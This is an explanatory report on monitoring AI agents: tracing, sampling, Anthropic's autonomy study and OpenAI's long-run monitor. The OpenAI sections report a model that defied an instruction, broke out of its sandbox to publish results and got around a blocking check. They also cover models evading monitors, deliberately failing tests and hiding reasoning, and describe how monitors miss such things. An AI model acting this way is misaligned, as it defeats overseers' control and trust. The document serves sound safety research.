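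Reading all 275 full traces cost $16.45, or about six cents per run, and reading the compact versions cost $1.91, or under one cent per run. The median full trace was about 108,000 tokens long. At those prices, the cost of having a model read whole trajectories is a smaller obstacle than the model's failure to recognise what it reads, although Steinder and Franke cite that cost as an argument against using whole trajectories as the unit of analysis.

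Some of the low scores reflect the choice of detector rather than a lack of evidence. The compact traces included a count of identical calls, so a few lines of ordinary code could have flagged an agent that repeated itself. DeepSeek-v4-pro listed that fault in only 2 of 25 cases. Zhang and colleagues left a rule-based detector for later work. Their results therefore measure how well general-purpose models without special training diagnose faults from traces, and combining fixed rules with models might do considerably better.

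The researchers also gave models the fault-free run of the same input for comparison. With it, Qwen3-14B, one of the smaller models, found oversized responses among its first three choices 55 percentage points more often, and slow tools 35 points more often. Detection of bypassed safety checks did not improve, and recognition of altered tool results fell by 5 to 15 points across the models tested. The comparison evidently helps more when a fault changes something measurable, such as a size or a duration, than when someone has to know which of two plausible texts is true. In production, a fault-free run of exactly the same task is rarely available.

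The researchers ran the study's agents at temperature 0 and attribute every difference between paired runs to the inserted fault. But temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs, as the Thinking Machines Lab experiment showed, so the model may have caused a few of the differences. An automated check confirmed that the faulty traces contained the expected evidence, although the delay was often masked when another agent was slow. When the researchers reran the detector, DeepSeek-v4-pro, on the same traces, it changed its first choice in 48 percent of cases. Its overall accuracy stayed within a point, but an operator who relied on one reading of one trace would get an unstable answer.

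Earlier work tried to locate faults that agents cause themselves. The 2025 benchmark Who&When consists of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people marked the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent. Later that year, *Abduct, Act, Predict* reported a step accuracy of 47.5 percent on the automatically generated part of the benchmark and 29.3 percent on the harder, hand-built part. Its method uses a model to work out whether a different action at a given step would have prevented the failure. These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who studied faults that come from the agent's surroundings.

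### Who writes the record

The spans described so far come from the agent's framework, the library that runs its loop. They are easy to interpret because the framework has access to the name of each tool, the arguments and the messages. But the framework can only record what someone has programmed it to record. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls that the automatic software does not cover. If the shop's developers forgot to do so for a new payment tool, the tree would show only two model calls with a gap of a fifth of a second between them.

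Writing the code that records an agent's steps takes time, because each agent framework has its own structure and keeps changing. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code. A separate tool checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the finished code.

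Suppliers have begun to write records too. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began offering export of OpenTelemetry traces from its platform as a public beta in October 2026. A gateway, a server between a company's agents and the models and tools they use, can also write records. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one that writes a span for every model or tool call that passes through it, including calls from scripts that nobody has adapted for tracing. These spans also include the identity behind a tool call and whether a policy blocked it, which partly answers the auditor's question. However, a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. Wang, whose company sells one, acknowledges that planning, searches and tools that run inside the application need separate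 recording.

A monitor can also record an agent's actions through the operating system. Whenever a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network, it makes a system call, which is a request to the core of the operating system. The monitor can record these calls without any cooperation from the agent's framework. This matters most for coding agents. If an agent runs a script called `cleanup.sh`, the framework's span contains the command and the text the script printed, but the system calls include every file the script deleted.

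System calls alone don't show why an agent acted. A deletion looks the same whether the user asked for it or a malicious web page tricked the agent into it. *AgentSight*, a 2025 paper by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, describes a tool that links system calls to the agent's exchanges with the model. The tool captures both with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system's core, and it can read the exchanges despite their encryption. A second language model helps link the two. The paper reports that the tool slowed programs by less than 3 percent and that, in case studies, it detected an attack through malicious instructions and an agent stuck in a wasteful loop. The case studies show that the approach can work, but they don't measure how often it misses faults.

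| | Spans from the agent's framework | System calls | AgentSight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records well | Tool names, timing and, if switched on, arguments and messages | Files, programs and network connections, including those a script uses | Messages to and from the model, together with the system calls that follow |
| What it misses | Tools without tracing code; what a script does after it starts | The purpose of an action; the content of encrypted traffic | Actions on other companies' servers; agents on machines the operator does not control |
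| In the refund run | The order of calls and, if switched on, the note's text and the sum | Several network connections | The note's text and the requested sum, once they appear in the model's messages |

For a refund, monitoring the operating system adds little, because the payment happens on another machine. The payment service is the most reliable source for the amount, and the shop could add it to that service's log.

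A framework writes its spans from inside the same program as the agent, and a coding agent with permission to edit its own settings could turn tracing off, deliberately or while fixing something else. A monitor in the operating system or at a gateway is harder for the agent to reach, though an agent with administrator rights might still stop the monitor or send its traffic by another route.

### How sampling loses the rare run

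Large web services usually sample their traces, storing a fraction and discarding the rest. This does no harm for most of the purposes that Google's engineers describe, because one percent of a million requests gives an accurate picture of typical response times. Agents add to the pressure to sample. Snowflake writes that they produce longer traces with more and larger spans, and that teams often drop some of this data to save money, "leaving gaps when they need the data most". Snowflake sells storage for such data and so has an interest in saying this, but more and larger spans do cost more to store.

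Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and overpays 20 of them. If the shop keeps a random one percent of traces, it stores about ten a day, with about an 18 percent chance that at least one shows an overpayment. If a particular refund is questioned later, there is a one in a hundred chance that the shop still has its trace. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the shop would keep on average one example per million refunds, or one in almost three years.

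The simplest sampling decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available then because they may affect the decision. For a model call, they are the operation name, provider, requested model, and server address and port. These are all the same for the correct refund and the faulty one.

Other systems wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, and usually keep traces that contain an error or took unusually long. This works well for a crashed database. The run with the 480-dollar payment had no errors and took 11.5 seconds, so such a system would probably discard it like any other successful refund. The shop could configure the system to keep every run in which a payment follows a memory read, but only after somebody had thought of that combination.

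The conventions let an operator keep the text of a run even when its spans are discarded. The operator can supply code that stores prompts and outputs elsewhere, and the tracing software should call that code regardless of the sampling decision. An investigator could then read the outdated note even if the shop had discarded the trace, provided the code had also saved an identifier for the run.

A shop of this size could avoid the problem by storing every run instead of a sample. The prompts and outputs of the faulty run total roughly 4,800 tokens, or about 20 kilobytes. A year of such refunds would take up around 7 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The stored prompts would include customers' personal data, but separate storage with strict access controls addresses this privacy concern better than randomly discarding 99 of every 100 runs.

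## Anthropic's study of tool calls and sessions

A shop can store every run of its own agent, but the company that supplies the model receives requests from thousands of customers' agents and does not know how the customers built them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore used the single tool call as the unit of observation for customers' agents, and the session for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

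### Why Anthropic needed two units

Customers' programs send prompts to Claude and receive its output through Anthropic's public API. One agent may send fifty requests during a run, while another splits the same work among five subagents, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link such requests into sessions. Matching requests whose conversations begin with the same text would fail whenever an agent replaced old messages with a summary or gave part of the task to a subagent with a fresh conversation. Anthropic therefore analysed a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls instead of guessing how its customers' agents were designed.

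Anthropic's study says that it had to examine tool calls in isolation and could not reconstruct how they combine into longer sequences. "In isolation" is slightly too strong, because the model that classified each call also received the agent's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. The model had no information about what the agent did afterwards, what other agents did on the same task, or whether two calls in the sample came from the same run.

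Anthropic supplies the program that runs the agent's loop in Claude Code, so Anthropic can link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish. But people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering.

A customer whose agent writes OpenTelemetry spans can link the calls through the conversation identifier, but that record belongs to the customer. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on linking requests while protecting privacy. A shared identifier would solve the technical problem, but it would also reveal more about each customer's business to the supplier.

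### Findings from single calls

Claude scored each sampled call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and 10 means that the action could cause substantial harm. Autonomy is low if the agent appears to be following explicit instructions and high if it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. These are some of the clusters with high average risk or autonomy:

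| Cluster of tool calls | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that leaks access keys, disguised as a normal feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The great majority of calls were low-risk, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent of all calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way. Humans appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent of calls on complex tasks.

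Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. *TraceDance* (2026) suggests this may happen because software around an agent often sends the model automatic reminders under the label "user". In the sessions it collected, people had written only 74.8 percent of the "user" inputs to Claude Code and 30.8 percent of those to OpenClaw, another agent.

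Anthropic also could not tell whether the actions had real effects. It did not know whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The rest of the session might have settled some of these cases, for instance if the agent later reported a test score.

### Findings from Claude Code sessions

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. In the study, Anthropic calls this stretch a "turn", using the word more broadly than its documentation does.

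The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to it. The 99.9th percentile has fallen somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users brought different work.

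Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It points to an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure is not directly comparable with the 45 minutes, because METR measures how long a person would need and the 45 minutes is how long Claude Code ran.

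Anthropic also studied how people supervise the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40 percent. The rise does not necessarily mean less oversight, because experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains that people stop approving every action and instead watch the work and step in when needed. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that require more correction, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action.

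In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

None of these findings could have come from the API sample, because a single call does not show when the agent started or stopped working, or whether the user interrupted it a minute later. To measure how supervision changes with experience, Anthropic also had to link many sessions from the same user.

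Claude Code data could not have shown agents retrieving medical records or trading cryptocurrency across thousands of customers' systems. That gap comes from who uses the product, not from analyzing whole sessions. Anthropic could also have scored every tool call in Claude Code for risk, but the post reports risk scores only for the API, so readers cannot compare risk per call with risk per session for the same activity.

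### How the denominator changes the answer

In an invented example, a company's coding agent completes 100 sessions of 50 tool calls each. Of the 5,000 calls, 40 delete something that nobody can restore. Counted per call, 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible. The share of sessions with at least one such deletion depends on how the deletions are distributed:

| Where the 40 deletions occur | Share of calls | Share of sessions |
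|---|---|---|
| All in one session | 0.8% | 1% |
| At random | 0.8% | About 33% |
| In 40 different sessions | 0.8% | 40% |

For the middle row, the chance that a session contains no deletion is 0.992 to the 50th power, or about 0.67. A sample of unlinked calls cannot distinguish the three cases, and Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent for irreversible actions would fit any of them. The share per call is the right figure for estimating how many confirmation requests a safeguard would generate, but estimating how many tasks might leave permanent damage requires the share per session.

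Neither share covers harm from a combination of actions. Reading a customer list and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that does one and then the other may have leaked the list. Finding such cases requires judging the whole sequence, as OpenAI did when it monitored a long-running model.

Counting calls instead of sessions also affects which industries appear to use agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of the API calls, but sampling by call gives more weight to agents that make many calls, as Anthropic warns in its list of limitations. If a company's agents complete one coding session with 1,000 calls and 100 refund sessions with three calls each, coding accounts for 77 percent of the calls and 1 percent of the sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the share of calls as evidence that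 few agents work in other fields. The headline may still be right, but a share of calls cannot establish it.

### How much a session contains

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how long real sessions are. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. Both agents save a log of each session by default. The researchers wanted the data for designing faster model servers, but their definitions and counts are also useful for monitoring.

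They divide the work into three levels: sessions, requests and steps. A session keeps the agent's accumulated context until the session ends. Within a session, the user makes one or more requests, each a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test. The agent carries out each request in steps. A step is one model call plus any tool calls specified in the model's output. Anthropic's study uses "turn" to mean roughly a request, while Anthropic's documentation uses it to mean a step.

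| Per session | Average | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9.2 | 1 | 137 |
| Steps that follow a user's message | 8.9 | 1 | 129 |
| Steps that follow a tool result | 73.6 | 15 | 1,107 |
| Tool calls | 101.4 | 25 | 1,438 |

The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has since grown to cover 665,453 steps. Its figures are similar, with an average of 92.3 tool calls per session and a median of 23.

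The averages are far above the medians because a few very long sessions account for much of the work. Session length affects any rate measured per session. If 0.8 percent of calls were irreversible and occurred at random, a session with the median 25 calls would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and a session with 101 calls would have a 56 percent chance. These percentages only illustrate the effect of length, since the 0.8 percent comes from Anthropic's customers and the session lengths come from a small group of developers.

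Session length also depends on users' habits. Someone who starts a new session for every task produces many short ones, while someone who leaves a window open for a week produces a single long one. In TraceLab, the average session lasted 8.2 hours, but agents spent 92 percent of that time waiting for the user. If developers stopped closing their sessions, the share of sessions with a risky action would rise even though the agents behaved as before.

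Requests avoid this problem, and TraceLab's figures for them are fairly close to Anthropic's. The median request took 38 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for Anthropic's median turn. The longest requests took more time in TraceLab, where one in a hundred exceeded 44 minutes. That may be because this group's work is more demanding, but TraceLab also counts some time spent waiting for a user's answer or approval as tool time.

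The amount of work in a tool call also varies. By the paper's totals, Claude Code made about 53 calls per session and Codex about 183. Among the Codex calls with usable timings, nearly a quarter used a tool that sends input to a running command or waits for it to finish. If an agent starts a deletion and checks on it nine times, one of its ten calls is risky. An agent that waited for the same command to finish would make only one call, which would be risky. An agent can therefore look safer per call just because its tools split the work into more calls.

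Even for the same product, counts from two studies may not match. Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance* averaged 52.4 tool calls, almost the same as in TraceLab, but only 23.7 "agent turns", compared with about 52 steps in TraceLab. The users may have worked differently, but because the tool-call averages are so close, it is more likely that the two studies counted turns differently.

### How Anthropic protects privacy, and what it costs

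Anthropic studied the calls and sessions without its staff reading them, using a tool now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool for conversations with Claude. A model reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. The tool groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The tool discards groups that come from too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts see only the descriptions and counts.

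These steps make the results hard to check. If Claude scores a dangerous command as harmless, no analyst will read the conversation and notice the error. Anthropic tested its labels against internal data where possible and let Claude answer "not inferable" when the evidence was thin. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier found that the tool sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into the right topics with 94 percent accuracy. But scores for risk and autonomy are judgements of a model's behaviour, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing that accuracy for such judgements, which the original tests did not cover.

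The appendix also explains that the instructions for writing descriptions encourage Claude to identify harm clearly, so a group's title may sound worse than most of the conversations in it. Two analyses of the same data will produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to estimate how common something is, and the groups for examples of what each category contains.

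Aggregation can also hide the cases that a safety monitor most needs to find. If only one customer runs an unusually dangerous agent, the minimum group size removes it from the results. An average can hide a single dangerous action, because 999 calls with a risk of 2 and one with a risk of 10 average 2.0. In the refund example, the payments of 240 and 480 dollars would probably be grouped together as routine refunds, and nobody could open the group to compare them.

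In exchange, users get considerable but incomplete privacy protection. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify people from data that Anthropic prepared for release in August 2026, and failed. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of the tool with artificial medical conversations and showed that private details could still leak through the tool's layers of protection. Anthropic considers such an attack on its live system possible but impractical.

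Zhu and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice about what to keep. Their public data use pseudonyms and omit the text of messages and tool calls, but preserve each step's timing, amount of text and links to other steps. Anyone can check the number of tool calls in a session and test a different definition of a step, but they can't tell from the public data whether a command listed a folder's files or deleted them.

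## OpenAI's monitoring of a long-running model

Anthropic counted tool calls and sessions after the event to learn how people use agents, whereas OpenAI had to judge runs that were still in progress. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an OpenAI company post of 20 July, describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model took kinds of unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. The post cites no outside check of this account.

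### The incidents and OpenAI's argument

In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's chat software, but the contest's rules were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. Its sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, should have prevented the upload, but the model searched for about an hour, found a weakness and published the results. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another incident, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, but it then found a way around the check.

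Many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI argues that this is no longer enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. A model that works for days also has time to learn which actions a control lets through. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) makes a similar argument about deliberate misuse, where someone can split a harmful goal into plausible requests, some of which only define parts of a command that the agent executes later.

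OpenAI's incidents only partly support its argument. A monitor with access to the Slack instruction could have flagged the public upload as a single action. When the model tried to get the private solutions, it wrote in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was getting around the check, so a monitor could have caught that step by reading that text. In both cases the monitor needed some context, but not every step of the run. The hour of searching is better evidence for OpenAI's view, because one failed attempt to reach an outside network is ordinary, but a long series of different attempts suggests that the agent is looking for a way out.

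### What the monitor reads and when it intervenes

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and gave users a better view of long sessions. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to improve at this. The new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

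OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with a new model in September, gives more detail about a similar monitor for customers' agents. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the conversation. It runs alongside the agent, which does not wait for approval before each action. If the monitor detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. Users of some products can then review what happened and resume, but API conversations that the monitor stops cannot continue. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this monitoring but gives no figure.

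To test the internal monitor, OpenAI put the model back into a "small set" of situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The post does not give the number of situations, the share of actions caught or the rate of false alarms. The model chose its actions again in this test, which OpenAI calls a replay. OpenAI warns in a footnote that the model might not misbehave in the same way each time, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. A before-and-after comparison of so few reruns is therefore weak evidence about the monitor.

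The severity ratings also call for some caution, because OpenAI does not say in the post whether it based them on the outcome or on what the model attempted. One of the low-severity misses was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect, so a rating based on the outcome would be low, while one based on the attempt would be higher.

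OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it began restoring access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI might also have missed any circumvention that the monitor missed. The company made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

False alarms add up over a long run. Suppose a monitor checks a run after each of 1,000 steps, and each check of a harmless run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. If every alarm stops the run and the errors are independent, 63 percent of harmless runs will stop at least once. An operator can reduce false alarms by checking less often or requiring stronger evidence, but either change gives a real problem more time to develop.

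### When the record is too long

A run that lasts days may produce more text than a monitor can read at once. Even when the text fits, the monitor may miss the important part. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short trajectories did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-trajectory results did not predict this drop. An operator therefore has to test a monitor on trajectories as long as the ones it will monitor, and even 64 turns is short compared with a run of several days.

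The same tests included trajectories with no information to distinguish good cases from bad. Accuracy on these stayed between 49.6 and 50.3 percent at every length. Reading more of the refund run would not help a monitor either, because the run does not include the current policy.

*LongGuard* (2026) separates two ways that long text can cause monitoring errors. The text may dilute a short unsafe passage, or its length alone may make the monitor unreliable. One test surrounds the unsafe passage with neutral text, and another repeats the passage until the text is equally long. If dilution is the main problem, a monitor could do better by reading the record in pieces, but it might then miss a harmful combination of steps spread across several pieces.

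Another option is to give the monitor a summary of the older steps. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which is about summaries that agents use as their own memory, points out that nobody can detect an error in such a summary from the summary alone. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that a summary may include a conclusion but omit the observation behind it. A summary of the faulty refund might say "Checked refund rules; full refund due". The monitor would have no reason to object, because the summary doesn't mention that the rules came from an old note.

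The remedy in *Semantic Context Handoff* is to keep the original actions and results in an archive that the agent can add to but not change, and to link the summary to that evidence. The links are designed for agents, but a monitor could also use them to check important statements. Summaries can also describe events that never happened. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists this among the errors of its automatic evaluator and instructs reviewers to compare each reported action with the original trajectory.

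It may also be unclear where a trajectory starts and ends, because some requests to OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier. According to OpenAI, the monitor still processes these requests and can send alerts, but it cannot join them into a trajectory or pause the conversation. Anthropic could not link its customers' API calls for much the same reason.

On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", its always-on agents. These agents have no finished run to judge, so an operator has to choose a period or task to review, such as a day's work or a single request, and a slow sequence of actions may extend beyond it. The card notes that users can also spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products. Monitoring then has to cover more than one trajectory, as it does when the behaviour is spread over many agents.

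### Judging an action, a window or a finished run

In the faulty refund, the agent looked up the order, read an outdated note and paid 480 dollars when 240 was due. Suppose that a monitor has the current policy, and that the order record shows the date of the return. The table compares four ways of using the monitor. The last column applies them to a longer invented run of 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each, with a moving window of 20 steps.

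| What the monitor judges | What it reads in the refund run | Can it catch the overpayment? | Tokens read in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action alone | The payment request | No, because the camera did cost 480 dollars | 0.5 million |
| A moving window of two actions | The note and the payment request | Probably not, because the return date is in the order record | 10 million |
| The finished run | All three calls and the closing message | Yes, after the payment | 0.5 million |
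| The whole record so far, before each action | The order, the note and the pending payment request | Yes, before the payment | 250 million |

A window of three actions would be enough here, but no fixed length is enough in every case. If the agent had exchanged 30 messages with the customer between reading the order and paying, even a 20-step window would have left out the return date.

The best way to work out what went wrong is to review the finished run. *StepGuard* (2026) has separate instructions for a model that judges one action and a model that judges a full trajectory. The second model has to identify what information the agent relied on, what happened as a result and which step was the first or main unsafe one. In the refund run, it could point to the payment and explain that the agent had relied on the note, but by then the money would already have gone.

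How much a monitor reads is a separate choice from when it gives its verdict. OpenAI's monitor for customers reads the trajectory so far, but the agent doesn't wait for it. The refund took 205 milliseconds, and a language model would rarely finish reading a trajectory in that time. To prevent the refund, the shop would have to hold it until the monitor gave its verdict.

Holding every action would be slow, and the table shows how the reading grows. The total is high because the monitor rereads the early steps hundreds of times, although a server can reuse some of its earlier work. Holding only the actions that nobody can undo would require less reading. If these make up 0.8 percent of calls, as in Anthropic's sample, the long run would contain eight of them, and reading the full record before each would take about 2 million tokens. This method suits payments and deletions, but it would be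 less effective against an hour-long search for a weakness in a sandbox, which may consist of many reversible commands.

OpenAI still checks some individual actions before they happen. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model assesses certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. When OpenAI tested how models react to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get around it in 5 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by trying a similar command again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A reviewer can recognise a retry only if it has a record of the earlier refusal, so some history helps even when judging a single command.

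A simpler check may work better when the rule is known. The shop's payment service could look up the return date and the policy and reject any sum that was too high. It would check one request at a time, without a language model or a trajectory. Whole-run monitoring is more useful for faults that nobody has written a rule for.

### Stopping at the right moment

A monitor that can interrupt a run must also decide when to do so. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,139 artificial trajectories that lead towards harm. The researchers marked the turn in each trajectory where the first sign of risk appears and the turn where continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one example, the first sign is a message that some files are tagged critical, and the harmful turn is a command to delete them in bulk without confirmation. A monitor should intervene after the message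 appears and before the deletion. The researchers gave 16 language models the growing record one turn at a time, and each model chose whether to continue or interrupt.

The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted in this window and named the specific risk in 40.7 percent of cases. It interrupted too early in 31.1 percent and too late in 0.7 percent. Its score was low partly because it often failed to name the risk, since the paper counts 68.2 percent of its results as on time. The 16 models' usual mistake was to stop a run before anything in it justified doing so. On average, they were early in 46.6 percent of cases and late in 0.4 percent.

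When Sun and colleagues also replaced openly alarming words with neutral ones, the models with publicly available weights lost most of their ability to intervene in time, while the leading closed models kept theirs. An outdated refund note contains no alarming words.

These results may not carry over to real agents. The researchers had a model write the trajectories and told it to make the simulated agent put efficiency before safety. They also made sure that each trajectory contained an early, neutrally worded sign of risk, which a real run may not have. GPT-4o did the first round of labelling, which may have helped its score, although a second model and human reviewers checked the labels. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

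### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it can help a monitor distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one when the actions are the same. An agent that fails a test on purpose may submit the same wrong answer as one that lacks the ability, but it may also have written down its plan in its chain of thought.

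OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) reported that a model that read other models' reasoning had detected them subverting tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The March work also found that when OpenAI penalised models in training for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. A company that wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence therefore has to avoid training the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

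OpenAI uses a score to measure how useful a record is to a monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of bad cases caught multiplied by the share of good cases passed. A monitor that gets 90 percent of both right scores 0.81. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Scores tend to rise as the model's reasoning gets longer.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this reasoning had become harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Monitors did worse on Astra when they read only the reasoning and generally worse when they read both, but better when they read only the actions and outputs. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence, and Astra more often wrote little or no reasoning. The gap mostly closed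 when the reasoning was longer, though not in every test. The better result for actions is partly misleading. In one test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra's actions were easier to detect because it hid the figures less skilfully.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can do this on request might also be able to hide a plan.

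Three of OpenAI's tests show where reading the actions as well makes up for the loss:

| What OpenAI instructed Astra to do | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that also read the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy system, after a message that a monitor reads its reasoning | Caught substantially fewer attacks than without the message | Caught every successful attack |
| Sabotage OpenAI's own software, in a simulation, while doing a normal task | Astra evaded it much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did | A specialised monitor missed almost none |
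| Deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection | Caught under 11 percent, against nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol | The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitor caught almost none, for either model |

An attack leaves traces in the actions, so a monitor can detect it without the reasoning. But a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary error, and once the reasoning no longer reveals that it was deliberate, the trajectory contains little other evidence. The regular monitor also did worse than the specialised one in the sabotage test, where Astra sometimes avoided the highest alert level, which pages the security team.

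OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during a programming task, a monitor that read everything always detected it. OpenAI concludes that checks on a model need to go beyond its written reasoning.

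OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI based these flags on the model's reasoning. If Astra reveals less of its misbehaviour there, some of the drop could come from weaker detection. Astra also did better in other tests that checked its actions, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

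The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra, and the system card includes its findings. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. An agent that needs to write less leaves less for a monitor to read, but the institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

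Customers see less of the model's reasoning than OpenAI does. The institute received only summaries, and up to 80 percent of them were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A shop that stored everything it received might still have no record of the model's reasoning at the step that mattered. It should keep what it gets, but it can't conclude that a run was sound because it found no suspicious remarks.

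*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, predicts that written reasoning will very probably be unable to serve its current purpose within a year. This forecast is based on one decline between models, but OpenAI itself expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting misbehaviour if later models decline as much. It is investigating monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text.

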